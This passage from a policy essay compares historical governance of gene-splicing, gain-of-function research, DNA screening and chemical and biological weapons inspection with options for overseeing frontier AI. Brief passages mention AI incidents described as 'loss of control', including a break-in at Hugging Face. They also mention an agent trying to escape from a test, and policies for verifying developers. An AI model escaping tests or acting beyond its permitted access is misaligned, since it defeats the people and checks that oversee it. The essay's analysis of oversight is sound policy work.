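Biologists lobbied hard against the stricter bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to regulate the work, with states and cities free to set tougher rules. Many scientists wanted one national standard, a disagreement similar to today's dispute over state AI laws. New evidence also suggested that the weakened *E. coli* used in laboratories could hardly live in a human gut, let alone start an epidemic. Kennedy gave up on his bill that autumn.

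The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted without waiting for Congress. It began hearings on a laboratory that Harvard was planning on the same day that NIH issued its guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, deeply distrusted the scientists. The council stopped the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, to study the experiments.

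The board recommended allowing the work with some extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. Its ordinance covered everyone in the city, including companies, which closed a gap that Asilomar and NIH had left open. The hearings also showed that ordinary people could study a technical danger without panicking. Biogen, which had paid for Gilbert's trip to Porton Down, later moved to Cambridge, where it could find out the rules in advance.

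Elsewhere, companies voluntarily asked NIH to approve their plans, including plans to grow more than ten litres of bacteria. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence in 1981 that industry was ignoring the guidelines. Companies had good commercial reasons to follow them:

- An accident could have revived the bills in Congress and led to lawsuits, in which a company that had ignored the guidelines would have looked negligent.
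- Many of their scientific partners depended on NIH grants.
- They needed the Food and Drug Administration to approve their medicines.
- Stanford, which licensed the patent on Boyer and Cohen's method, required licensees to follow the containment standards.

Compliance also became easier as NIH relaxed the rules, so nobody found out whether companies would have kept complying voluntarily if the rules had stayed burdensome and a competitor had ignored them.

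### Were the scientists protecting the public or themselves?

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists warned of the risks before anyone was hurt, kept to their own moratorium and wrote rules that a government could adopt and then adjust. Critics reply that the same scientists chose the guests, kept most of the public out and regulated themselves to avoid outside regulation.

The critics are partly right that self-interest motivated the scientists. Lawyers at Asilomar warned participants that they could be sued if an experiment hurt someone, and this made some of them readier to accept limits. But the rules still constrained research. NIH tightened them, and they were strict enough that a future Nobel laureate went to a military laboratory to comply.

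The Office of Technology Assessment thought the outcome reasonable, though it criticised the lack of public involvement at the start. It also suspected that wider consultation would have taken so long that self-regulation might have collapsed, because biologists were very eager to use the new technique.

The safety record doesn't show that the precautions prevented a disaster. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported in 1981 that most of the early fears had proved ill-founded, so there might have been no disaster even without the precautions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it for that reason. But in 1974 he and the others didn't know that most of the fears were ill-founded, and a delay of about seven months was a small sacrifice for finding out more.

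Excluding weapons and commerce from the agenda did more harm in the long run, because it postponed the hardest questions. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions have to work out rules with the public early, because it is too late once company scientists dominate a field.

### Making bird flu spread

The biologists at Asilomar had worried about creating a dangerous germ by mistake, but in 2011 two groups with NIH funding made one deliberately. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations health officials should watch for.

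That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. This was voluntary pre-publication review, like the NSA's scheme for cryptography. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

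The board reversed its advice in March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clearer that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air, and officials had found no practical way to share the details only with people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get that result. The Dutch government also made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*, much as the State Department had once demanded one for Bernstein's encryption program.

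By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses already existed and several people had read the methods. Reviewing such work before it starts makes more sense. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted.

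The US government lifted its pause on funding gain-of-function research in December 2017 and set up a health department review of such proposals before funding. Over the next five years, the department reviewed only a handful. Outsiders couldn't tell whether few scientists wanted to do this work or NIH was failing to forward proposals for review.

### The 2026 funding ban

The Covid-19 pandemic made the issue far more political, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to halt funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ harmful new abilities. He wanted a full policy within 120 days, but officials took more than 14 months.

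Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a policy, dated 20 July 2026, that bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and seeks or risks certain outcomes, such as helping a germ spread or resist treatment. An independent body will review borderline projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

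Wain-Hobson (2026), a longstanding critic of risky virology, welcomes the change in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He says the policy rules out recreating the 1918 flu virus and experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life.

Earlier policies relied mostly on lists of germs, which a scientist could check. The new policy should catch dangers that nobody thought to list, but researchers must guess how officials will judge their work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight. He thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease.

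Some early results support her concern. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, and about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had 120 days from July to explain how they would apply the policy.

The gap in the 1976 guidelines remains 50 years later. Universities with federal grants must now oversee some of their privately funded research, but a company that takes no federal money can avoid the policy. The administration wants to cover private research too, which would require Congress to pass a law.

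### Who pays for checking DNA orders?

Scientists can now order genes from companies that make DNA. With enough skill and the right pieces, someone could assemble a dangerous virus without having a sample. In 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check their customers and compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences. The American government issued voluntary guidance the next year.

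Screening costs money, largely because software flags many harmless orders that an expert then has to examine. A supplier that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner. The price advantage grows as DNA gets cheaper, because the cost of checking an order becomes a larger part of its price.

The government can reduce that advantage by telling its grantees where to shop. Suppose a supplier earns *m* on each order before screening, which costs *c*, and a fraction *f* of its orders come from customers who may buy only from companies that screen. If it screens, it earns *m* − *c* per order. If it refuses, it loses those customers, and its average profit over the original number of orders falls to (1 − *f*)*m*. Screening therefore pays when

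*f* > *c*/*m*.

If a supplier earns $10 per order before screening, and screening costs $4 per order, it will screen if more than 40% of its orders come from customers who buy only from suppliers that screen. A supplier that sells mainly to private or foreign buyers will not screen.

The Biden administration introduced a rule of this kind in 2024, due to take effect in April 2025. Trump's order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Even a well-enforced purchasing rule wouldn't stop a terrorist with private money from looking for a supplier that doesn't check.

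Screening can also fail. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A law requiring every supplier to screen orders would stop careful companies from losing business to careless domestic competitors, but officials would also have to place test orders like these to find out whether the screening worked.

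## Why did industry accept inspection for chemical weapons but resist it for biological ones?

A treaty can cover companies that a purchasing rule like the one for DNA misses, because each member country must apply it to every company on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, lets international inspectors into private factories. A similar plan for biological weapons collapsed in 2001. America's main drug industry association supported the chemical treaty and resisted the biological plan, so a general dislike of inspectors can't explain the difference.

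### How inspectors check a chemical plant

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol goes into some inks, for example, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons completely and sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their danger and commercial use. It also covers large factories that make other organic chemicals, because they could switch to making more dangerous ones.

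| | Example | Ordinary use | When inspectors come |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | Regularly, though a laboratory may make under 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it |
| **Schedule 2** | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | Above 10 tonnes a year, with 48 hours' notice |
| **Schedule 3** | Phosgene | Plastics | Above 200 tonnes a year, with five days' notice |
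| **Other organic chemicals** | Many | Many | Above 200 tonnes a year, with five days' notice |

Companies report their production to their own government, which sends a yearly declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors then visit sites to check the declaration's accuracy. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes a network of independent laboratories that analyse samples and must keep passing proficiency tests.

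Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If a country suspects that another member has a secret site, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that member's territory. The accused country may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and it has no right to refuse them. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote against it. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, considers the right to request these inspections a key element of the system, but no member used it in the treaty's first 25 years.

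Factories can protect their trade secrets through managed access, which the treaty sets out most fully for challenge inspections. Staff may put away documents, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. A company could therefore show that it wasn't making nerve agent while keeping its catalyst secret. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, its government must make every reasonable effort to address their compliance concerns another way.

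### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented 193 companies with more than 90% of America's capacity for basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The Federation was campaigning for the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but the industry's support was real and went back more than a decade.

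The association helped write the rules on inspections and confidential information. It tested them in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, as FAS's *Industry, business support CWC* recounts. Governments held trials too. These trials let companies find out what an inspection would reveal while negotiators could still change the text. In 1989 the world's chemical industry publicly backed a ban at a conference with governments in Canberra. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence think tank, considers support from industry and civil society critical to many countries' decisions to ratify.

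Chemical companies had one reason to help with the treaty in their concern for their public image. People had associated the industry with poison gas since the First World War, and in the 1980s Iraq made gas partly with materials from Western suppliers. In March 1997, according to a report that FAS reproduced, an industry association executive was still complaining that senators were surprised to find a chemical lobbyist supporting the treaty.

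Companies also had money at stake. The treaty barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it from April 2000. Anyone exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries needed a certificate from the buyer's government stating how the buyer would use them. If the United States stayed out, its companies would lose customers to German and Japanese competitors. The association put the possible loss at $600 million in exports a year, which was a small part of the industry's total but easy to avoid. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

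The inspection rules for chemical weapons nearly satisfied governments, researchers and companies. Governments learned what factories were making, and researchers could still make small amounts of dangerous chemicals. A company that followed the rules lost little to its rivals, because nearly every major chemical producer had to follow them too.

The United States insisted on exceptions to chemical weapons inspections. Its president can refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and inspectors can't send American samples to foreign laboratories. If other countries copied these exceptions, inspections would be much less useful.

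Industry's support also has limits. ICCA, the international chemical industry council, objects that some of the OPCW's work on general chemical safety implies that the industry is unsafe. Companies accepted inspections for a single purpose, but they don't want the OPCW to become a second safety regulator.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or keeping germ weapons but gives nobody the power to check. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Many Western officials were willing to do without them because the United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969 and they thought such weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest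 germ weapons programme in history.

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a compromise of 218 pages. It had three main parts:

- **Declarations.** Governments would list their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and certain work with dangerous germs.
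- **Visits.** Inspectors would visit a random selection of declared sites, and could ask for explanations of unclear declarations.
- **Investigations.** A member could request an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility.

Tóth's text also contained managed access rules very like those in the chemical treaty.

### What drug companies feared

In July 1998, PhRMA, the main American drug industry association, objected to inspections, warning of lost proprietary information, damaged reputations and extra costs that would make medicines more expensive. BWPP, a network of groups that monitor the Biological Weapons Convention, quotes this warning in *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* but rejects the idea that inspections would give away secrets and achieve nothing.

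Drug companies did have more to hide. A new medicine can take over a decade to develop, and the microbe that produces it may be one of the company's most valuable secrets. Unlike a chemical sample, a few living cells taken by an inspector can multiply enough to supply a production line. Mahley (2001), the American ambassador to the talks, added in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that a plant's total capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and its layout can show competitors how to produce more efficiently.

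Managed access could let a biological plant hide its trade secrets, but inspectors might then have little left to examine. A chemical company can usually conceal its recipe and still show that it isn't making nerve agent, whereas in a biological plant the strain and growth conditions are both the recipe and the evidence inspectors need.

Drug companies became warier of inspections after Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994, under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the State Department handled the visit poorly. The chemical industry, by contrast, had learned about inspections from trials it helped to run.

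Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Drug companies wanted a stricter rule for biological weapons, with no investigation starting unless three-quarters voted in favour. On a council of 41, 11 members could then block an investigation, the same number that can let one proceed under the chemical rule.

Industry was not united, though. In later work for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, a group of American drug and biotechnology experts called for stronger international measures than the Bush administration had proposed. *Compliance Through Science* reports their view that the administration's ideas could lead to weak and fragmented action. They spoke as individuals, and their employers had made no commitments.

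### Was biology too hard to inspect?

On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the other delegations that the United States rejected the draft and that no amendment could save it. He thought it was too weak to catch cheats and would put innocent sites at too much risk.

Mahley's technical argument was that chemical production is easier to inspect than biological production. The ingredients of chemical weapons are often toxic and corrosive, so factories that make them need recognisable equipment, and economics limits how many there are. If inspectors found an undeclared factory of this kind, the missing declaration would itself be suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could make weapons. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that the list kept changing. Random visits to a small share of such sites would mostly take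 place in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

Much of this is right, but Mahley made chemical inspection sound more thorough than it is. In recent years the OPCW has carried out about 240 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 sites that qualify, so a typical factory has perhaps a 5% chance of a visit in any year. The protocol's supporters also wanted governments that were considering cheating to worry that a strange declaration, an informer or an outbreak would bring investigators. They never expected random visits to find every hidden weapon.

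Iraq, the best practical test, shows that biological inspection can work. In 1995 UN inspectors forced the country to admit that it had made germ weapons, partly by tracing imports of many tonnes of growth medium (food for bacteria) that its hospitals could not have needed. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspectors still needed four years, even with much more power than the protocol would have given them. The technical objection is a strong reason not to rely on the protocol to find a small, careful programme. It is a weaker reason to reject the whole plan, because the alternative was no compulsory declarations at all.

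### What the military wanted to keep secret

Mahley said openly that the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and so the most to lose. Declarations and visits could show an enemy which germs American vaccines could not stop.

Some of the programme was also embarrassing. In September 2001 *New York Times* journalists revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment, tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a vaccine-resistant form of anthrax. Officials said the work was all defensive, which the treaty allows. An inspector could easily have suspected that it was offensive, as Americans would certainly have done if a rival had carried out the same work.

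Secrecy also carried risks. In autumn 2001, somebody posted anthrax to politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, though an expert review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

Other governments share the blame for the collapse of the talks. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, some fifty countries supported finishing them. But some delegations wanted members to give up their separate export controls once the protocol took effect, which Washington would never have accepted. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* describes the hard-line non-aligned countries as no keener on a protocol than the United States. The other countries could have gone ahead without the Americans, but Rissanen (2001),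 in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*, reported that they decided not to.

Drug companies helped weaken the biological weapons protocol, which made it easier for the US government to defend its complaint that the protocol was too weak. But the companies were not the only reason it failed.

### Secrets, sales and reputation

A simple comparison shows why the same inspection could suit one company and not another. Suppose inspections cost a company *k* a year and have a probability *p* of leaking secrets worth *V*. If its country stays out of the treaty, it loses trade worth *T*. Its commercial interest is to join when

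*T* > *k* + *pV*.

The $600 million of threatened exports averages $300,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 American companies that FAS expected the chemical treaty to affect, although a few exporters would have lost most of it. To use invented numbers, if inspections cost a company $50,000 a year and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a secret worth $100 million, the total expected cost would be $60,000. That is less than $300,000, so the company should support the treaty.

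A drug company with a secret worth $5 billion and no trade to lose faces an expected cost of $550,000 and gets nothing in return. Even if managed access made leaks impossible, the company would still have to pay the remaining $50,000. Better protection for secrets would have reduced the drug industry's opposition, but it would not have made drug companies lobby for the protocol as chemical companies did for their treaty.

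Reputation widened the gap between the two industries' attitudes to inspection. Chemical companies could use inspections to distance themselves from poison gas, but most people thought of drug companies as makers of cures, so a visit from weapons inspectors could only raise doubts about them.

Trade and reputation best explain the companies' positions, but they explain the American government's less well. By the 1990s the government was already destroying its chemical weapons and had fairly little to hide from chemical inspectors, while its secret biodefence work was growing. Because germ weapons factories are hard to recognise, officials also had a respectable argument for rejecting biological inspection, which several agencies opposed for their own reasons.

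### What the chemical treaty missed in Syria and Russia

By November 2026 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. They have destroyed all the stockpiles they originally declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, with the United States finishing last in 2023. The convention's worst failures have involved weapons that governments hid.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under Western pressure after a sarin attack near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites, and by the next year the OPCW had confirmed that the declared stockpile was destroyed. Assad kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a country this way. Inspectors could not search properly until Assad fell in December 2024. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons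 watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that they found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets and suspect another 100 sites. Syria began destroying the newly found weapons in August 2026, a month after it regained its voting rights.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. Within six months, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, and a woman named Dawn Sturgess later died. Britain blames Russia. In a November 2026 speech, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain also accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny twice and using riot-control agents against Ukrainian troops. The treaty lets police use those agents but bans them in war. Russia denies breaking the treaty. Britain is not neutral, but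 OPCW laboratories independently confirmed the nerve agents in the 2018 attack and in Navalny's 2020 poisoning.

An assassin needs so little nerve agent that factory inspections would probably never detect its production. At that scale, a ban on chemical weapons is almost as hard to verify as a ban on biological ones. The trade limits don't help against members that cheat, because they only penalize countries outside the treaty.

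The OPCW's more immediate problem is money. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in October 2026 the organization's head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that it was running out of cash because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time. She said it might have to cut its work in Syria.

### The biological talks in 2026

Members of the biological treaty are discussing verification again, along with six other subjects. They failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 and met again in February. CBW Events (2026), a service that reports daily from the meetings, says they approved a paragraph on expanding the treaty's small support office but left the number of staff blank.

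In August, negotiators made some progress on a body to review new science. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that they remained divided over transfer controls. Much as in 2001, some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports. Negotiators had five days left, 7 to 11 December, to finish their recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

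The American position changed in one respect in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify the treaty. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, an enthusiastic blog essay, imagines software that searches DNA orders, equipment purchases and scientific papers for signs of a weapons programme. This would spare drug companies most visits. But a suspicious purchase can have an innocent explanation, so inspectors would still need the right to enter the building and check.

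## Which of these arrangements could work for frontier AI?

The arrangements that lasted in nuclear power and chemical arms control met most of five conditions, and the ones that collapsed met few of them:

- **A chokepoint.** Somebody controls a scarce input or step that everyone needs.
- **Verifiable conduct.** Outsiders can check what a member does without taking its word for it.
- **A shared penalty.** One member's failure hurts all the others, so they have a reason to watch each other.
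- **A cost for staying outside.** Whoever refuses to join loses customers, trade or insurance.
- **A separate overseer.** The body that enforces the rules doesn't also have the job of promoting the technology.

| | Chokepoint | Verifiable conduct | Shared penalty | Cost of staying outside | Separate overseer | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear plants after 1979** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
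| **Chemical weapons treaty** | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| **Gene-splicing rules of 1976** | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| **Encryption controls, 1990s** | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Biological weapons protocol** | No | Weakly | No | No | Planned | Never started |
| **Frontier AI, December 2026** | Yes, but leaking | Partly | Weakly | In Europe | Mostly not | |

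These are rough judgements about five cases, so they can't prove that an arrangement needs every condition. The gene-splicing rules met about half of the conditions and still lasted, probably because the dangers turned out to be small and officials kept relaxing the rules.

### Chips and the open-weight lag

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, can build the machines TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. This makes chip production a narrower chokepoint than uranium, which many countries mine.

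But the three companies are in different countries, and each government has its own exporters to think about. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Amodei supports a new measure to limit China's access to chips, but that it is meeting opposition in the Netherlands. Smugglers also get around the limits. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

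Developers also keep learning to do more with fewer chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years. Chip controls can affect who gets a new capability first, but they can't keep it scarce for long.

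How long the chokepoint lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch put the gap at about a year in 2024 and, with a different measure, at about three months in late 2025. In June 2026, Mallaby estimated that Chinese developers were eight months behind. The next month, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, says it almost equalled the top OpenAI and Anthropic models much sooner than many people had expected. Some observers suspected that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, or had used Nvidia chips that export controls were supposed to keep out of China. Nobody has proved either, but either would be a way around the chokepoint.

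The lag limits what any agreement among American developers can achieve. If open-weight models are six months behind, a developer that withholds a hacking model gives defenders about six months to repair their software before anyone can download an equivalent. Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese model to fight July's attack because the safeguards on American models got in the way, according to a story listed in Kahn's newsletter.

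### Checking what developers do

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a way to verify agreements about training:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each advanced chip.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is processing.
3. The developer keeps detailed records of its training runs.
4. Inspectors pick some chips at random, repeat short stretches of the recorded training and check that the results match the fingerprints.

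Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a secret training run uses 1% of a developer's chips and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of the chips used in the run. A fingerprint also doesn't reveal the model, so the developer can protect its secrets much as a chemical plant does under managed access.

This works only for chips on the register. A hidden data centre would go unchecked, as Syria's undeclared weapons did, though its electricity use would make it harder to hide than they were. No government runs such a system yet, and manufacturers would have to adapt their chips for it.

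Verifying how a developer uses a finished model is harder because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Developers also increasingly train models through reinforcement learning, in which models attempt tasks and are rewarded for success, and much of this looks the same on a chip as answering customers.

Evaluators inside a company can see what the chips don't record, if the company lets them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which outsiders would struggle to check. But the evaluators work under tight limits. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. None can read internal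 staff messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

### Who pays for a failure, and who can stay out?

After Three Mile Island, utilities feared that another company's accident would close their own plants. An AI company's interests are more mixed, because it may win customers from a rival that has an accident. Much of the penalty for the Hugging Face break-in has fallen on OpenAI alone. California sued the company in November, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as saying the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

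Some of the consequences did reach other companies. Meta had no part in the break-in, but it was among the six companies that signed the White House Accord two months later. A disaster that killed many people would probably hurt the whole industry. Governments could also create a shared penalty before such a disaster by requiring developers to insure each other through a mutual like the one Trout proposes.

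Countries and companies usually face no penalty for staying outside an AI agreement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the Paris call, a November declaration signed by six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

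PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join the EU in admitting only models that have passed safety tests and independent audits. The chemical weapons treaty used trade limits in a similar way. Such a rule would put more pressure on a company that sells subscriptions than on a developer that gives its model weights away, which has fewer sales to lose. A ban also can't stop people from downloading the weights, although governments could forbid large cloud companies to host them.

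In the United States, the overseer is also the promoter. CAISI, which tests models, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American companies sell their products. The government has also arranged to take a share of Nvidia's sales to China. CAISI is unstable, too. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for director because he once worked for Anthropic.

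### Amodei's aviation model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called in June 2026 for compulsory testing modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Every model above a certain level of training compute would be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release only because of these risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

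A government agency could do the testing, or officials could license private organisations to do it, an approach called a regulatory market. Amodei also says that the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

Aviation is an attractive model because flying on a large airline is extremely safe, even though manufacturers compete hard. But the FAA relies heavily on manufacturers' own employees to certify their aircraft. Boeing selected, managed and paid the employees who did this work.

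### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. The next summer, American Airlines, which had bought new jets only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a strong reason to present the software as a minor change.

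A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about this change. The FAA group they deceived was responsible for pilot training and had agreed to leave MCAS out of its training report. A jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

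A bad sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did.

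In a 2016 company survey of employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39% of those who answered said they had felt potential undue pressure. Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who act for it, and managers who interfere with them face fines. Manufacturers must also disclose software that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and their staff have better whistleblower protection.

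The reforms did not fix Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA limited production and increased its inspections. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume giving final approval to some new planes in alternate weeks.

Licensed private testers would be more independent than Boeing's certifying employees because they would not work for the developer. But a developer could still mislead them, and the pressure to release before a rival would be at least as strong as it was at Boeing. The largest difference is speed. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, while Google released four frontier models in roughly a month this autumn. Developers can also change a model after its tests by training it further or giving it new tools, much as Boeing changed MCAS, so a regulator would have to require new tests after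 important changes. Amodei's November principles cover the start of training and internal use, which his June plan did not.

### Learning from accidents, and paying the testers

Aviation's most useful lessons for AI may be about how to investigate accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't write rules or impose fines. Congress made it fully independent of the transport department in 1974, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. AI has no equivalent body. Outside evaluators investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but they depended on OpenAI for access.

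Aviation also has a scheme for reporting near misses. The FAA started it in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports within ten days. AI companies could use a similar scheme to report an agent that tried to escape from a test, so that their competitors could prepare for the same behaviour.

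Amodei's regulatory market also needs a good way to pay private auditors. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market in which the government can't tell thorough auditors from careless ones. In the model, paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe developers backfires.

Suppose that being thorough costs an auditor 1, and that developers behave safely only when their auditor is thorough. If the government pays 2 for each unsafe developer caught, a thorough auditor finds no one to catch and loses 1. A careless auditor loses nothing, so auditors stop investing in better tests and developers can behave unsafely again. Bova proposes paying every auditor 2 unless evidence emerges that it missed something it should have caught. A thorough auditor then earns 1 after costs, while a careless one loses the payment when its failure is discovered.

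The government must still be able to discover those failures, so it can't leave all the expertise to private companies. The incentives also work less well in Bova's model with about ten AI companies than with 50, and the frontier has fewer than ten leading developers.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers pay to police them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

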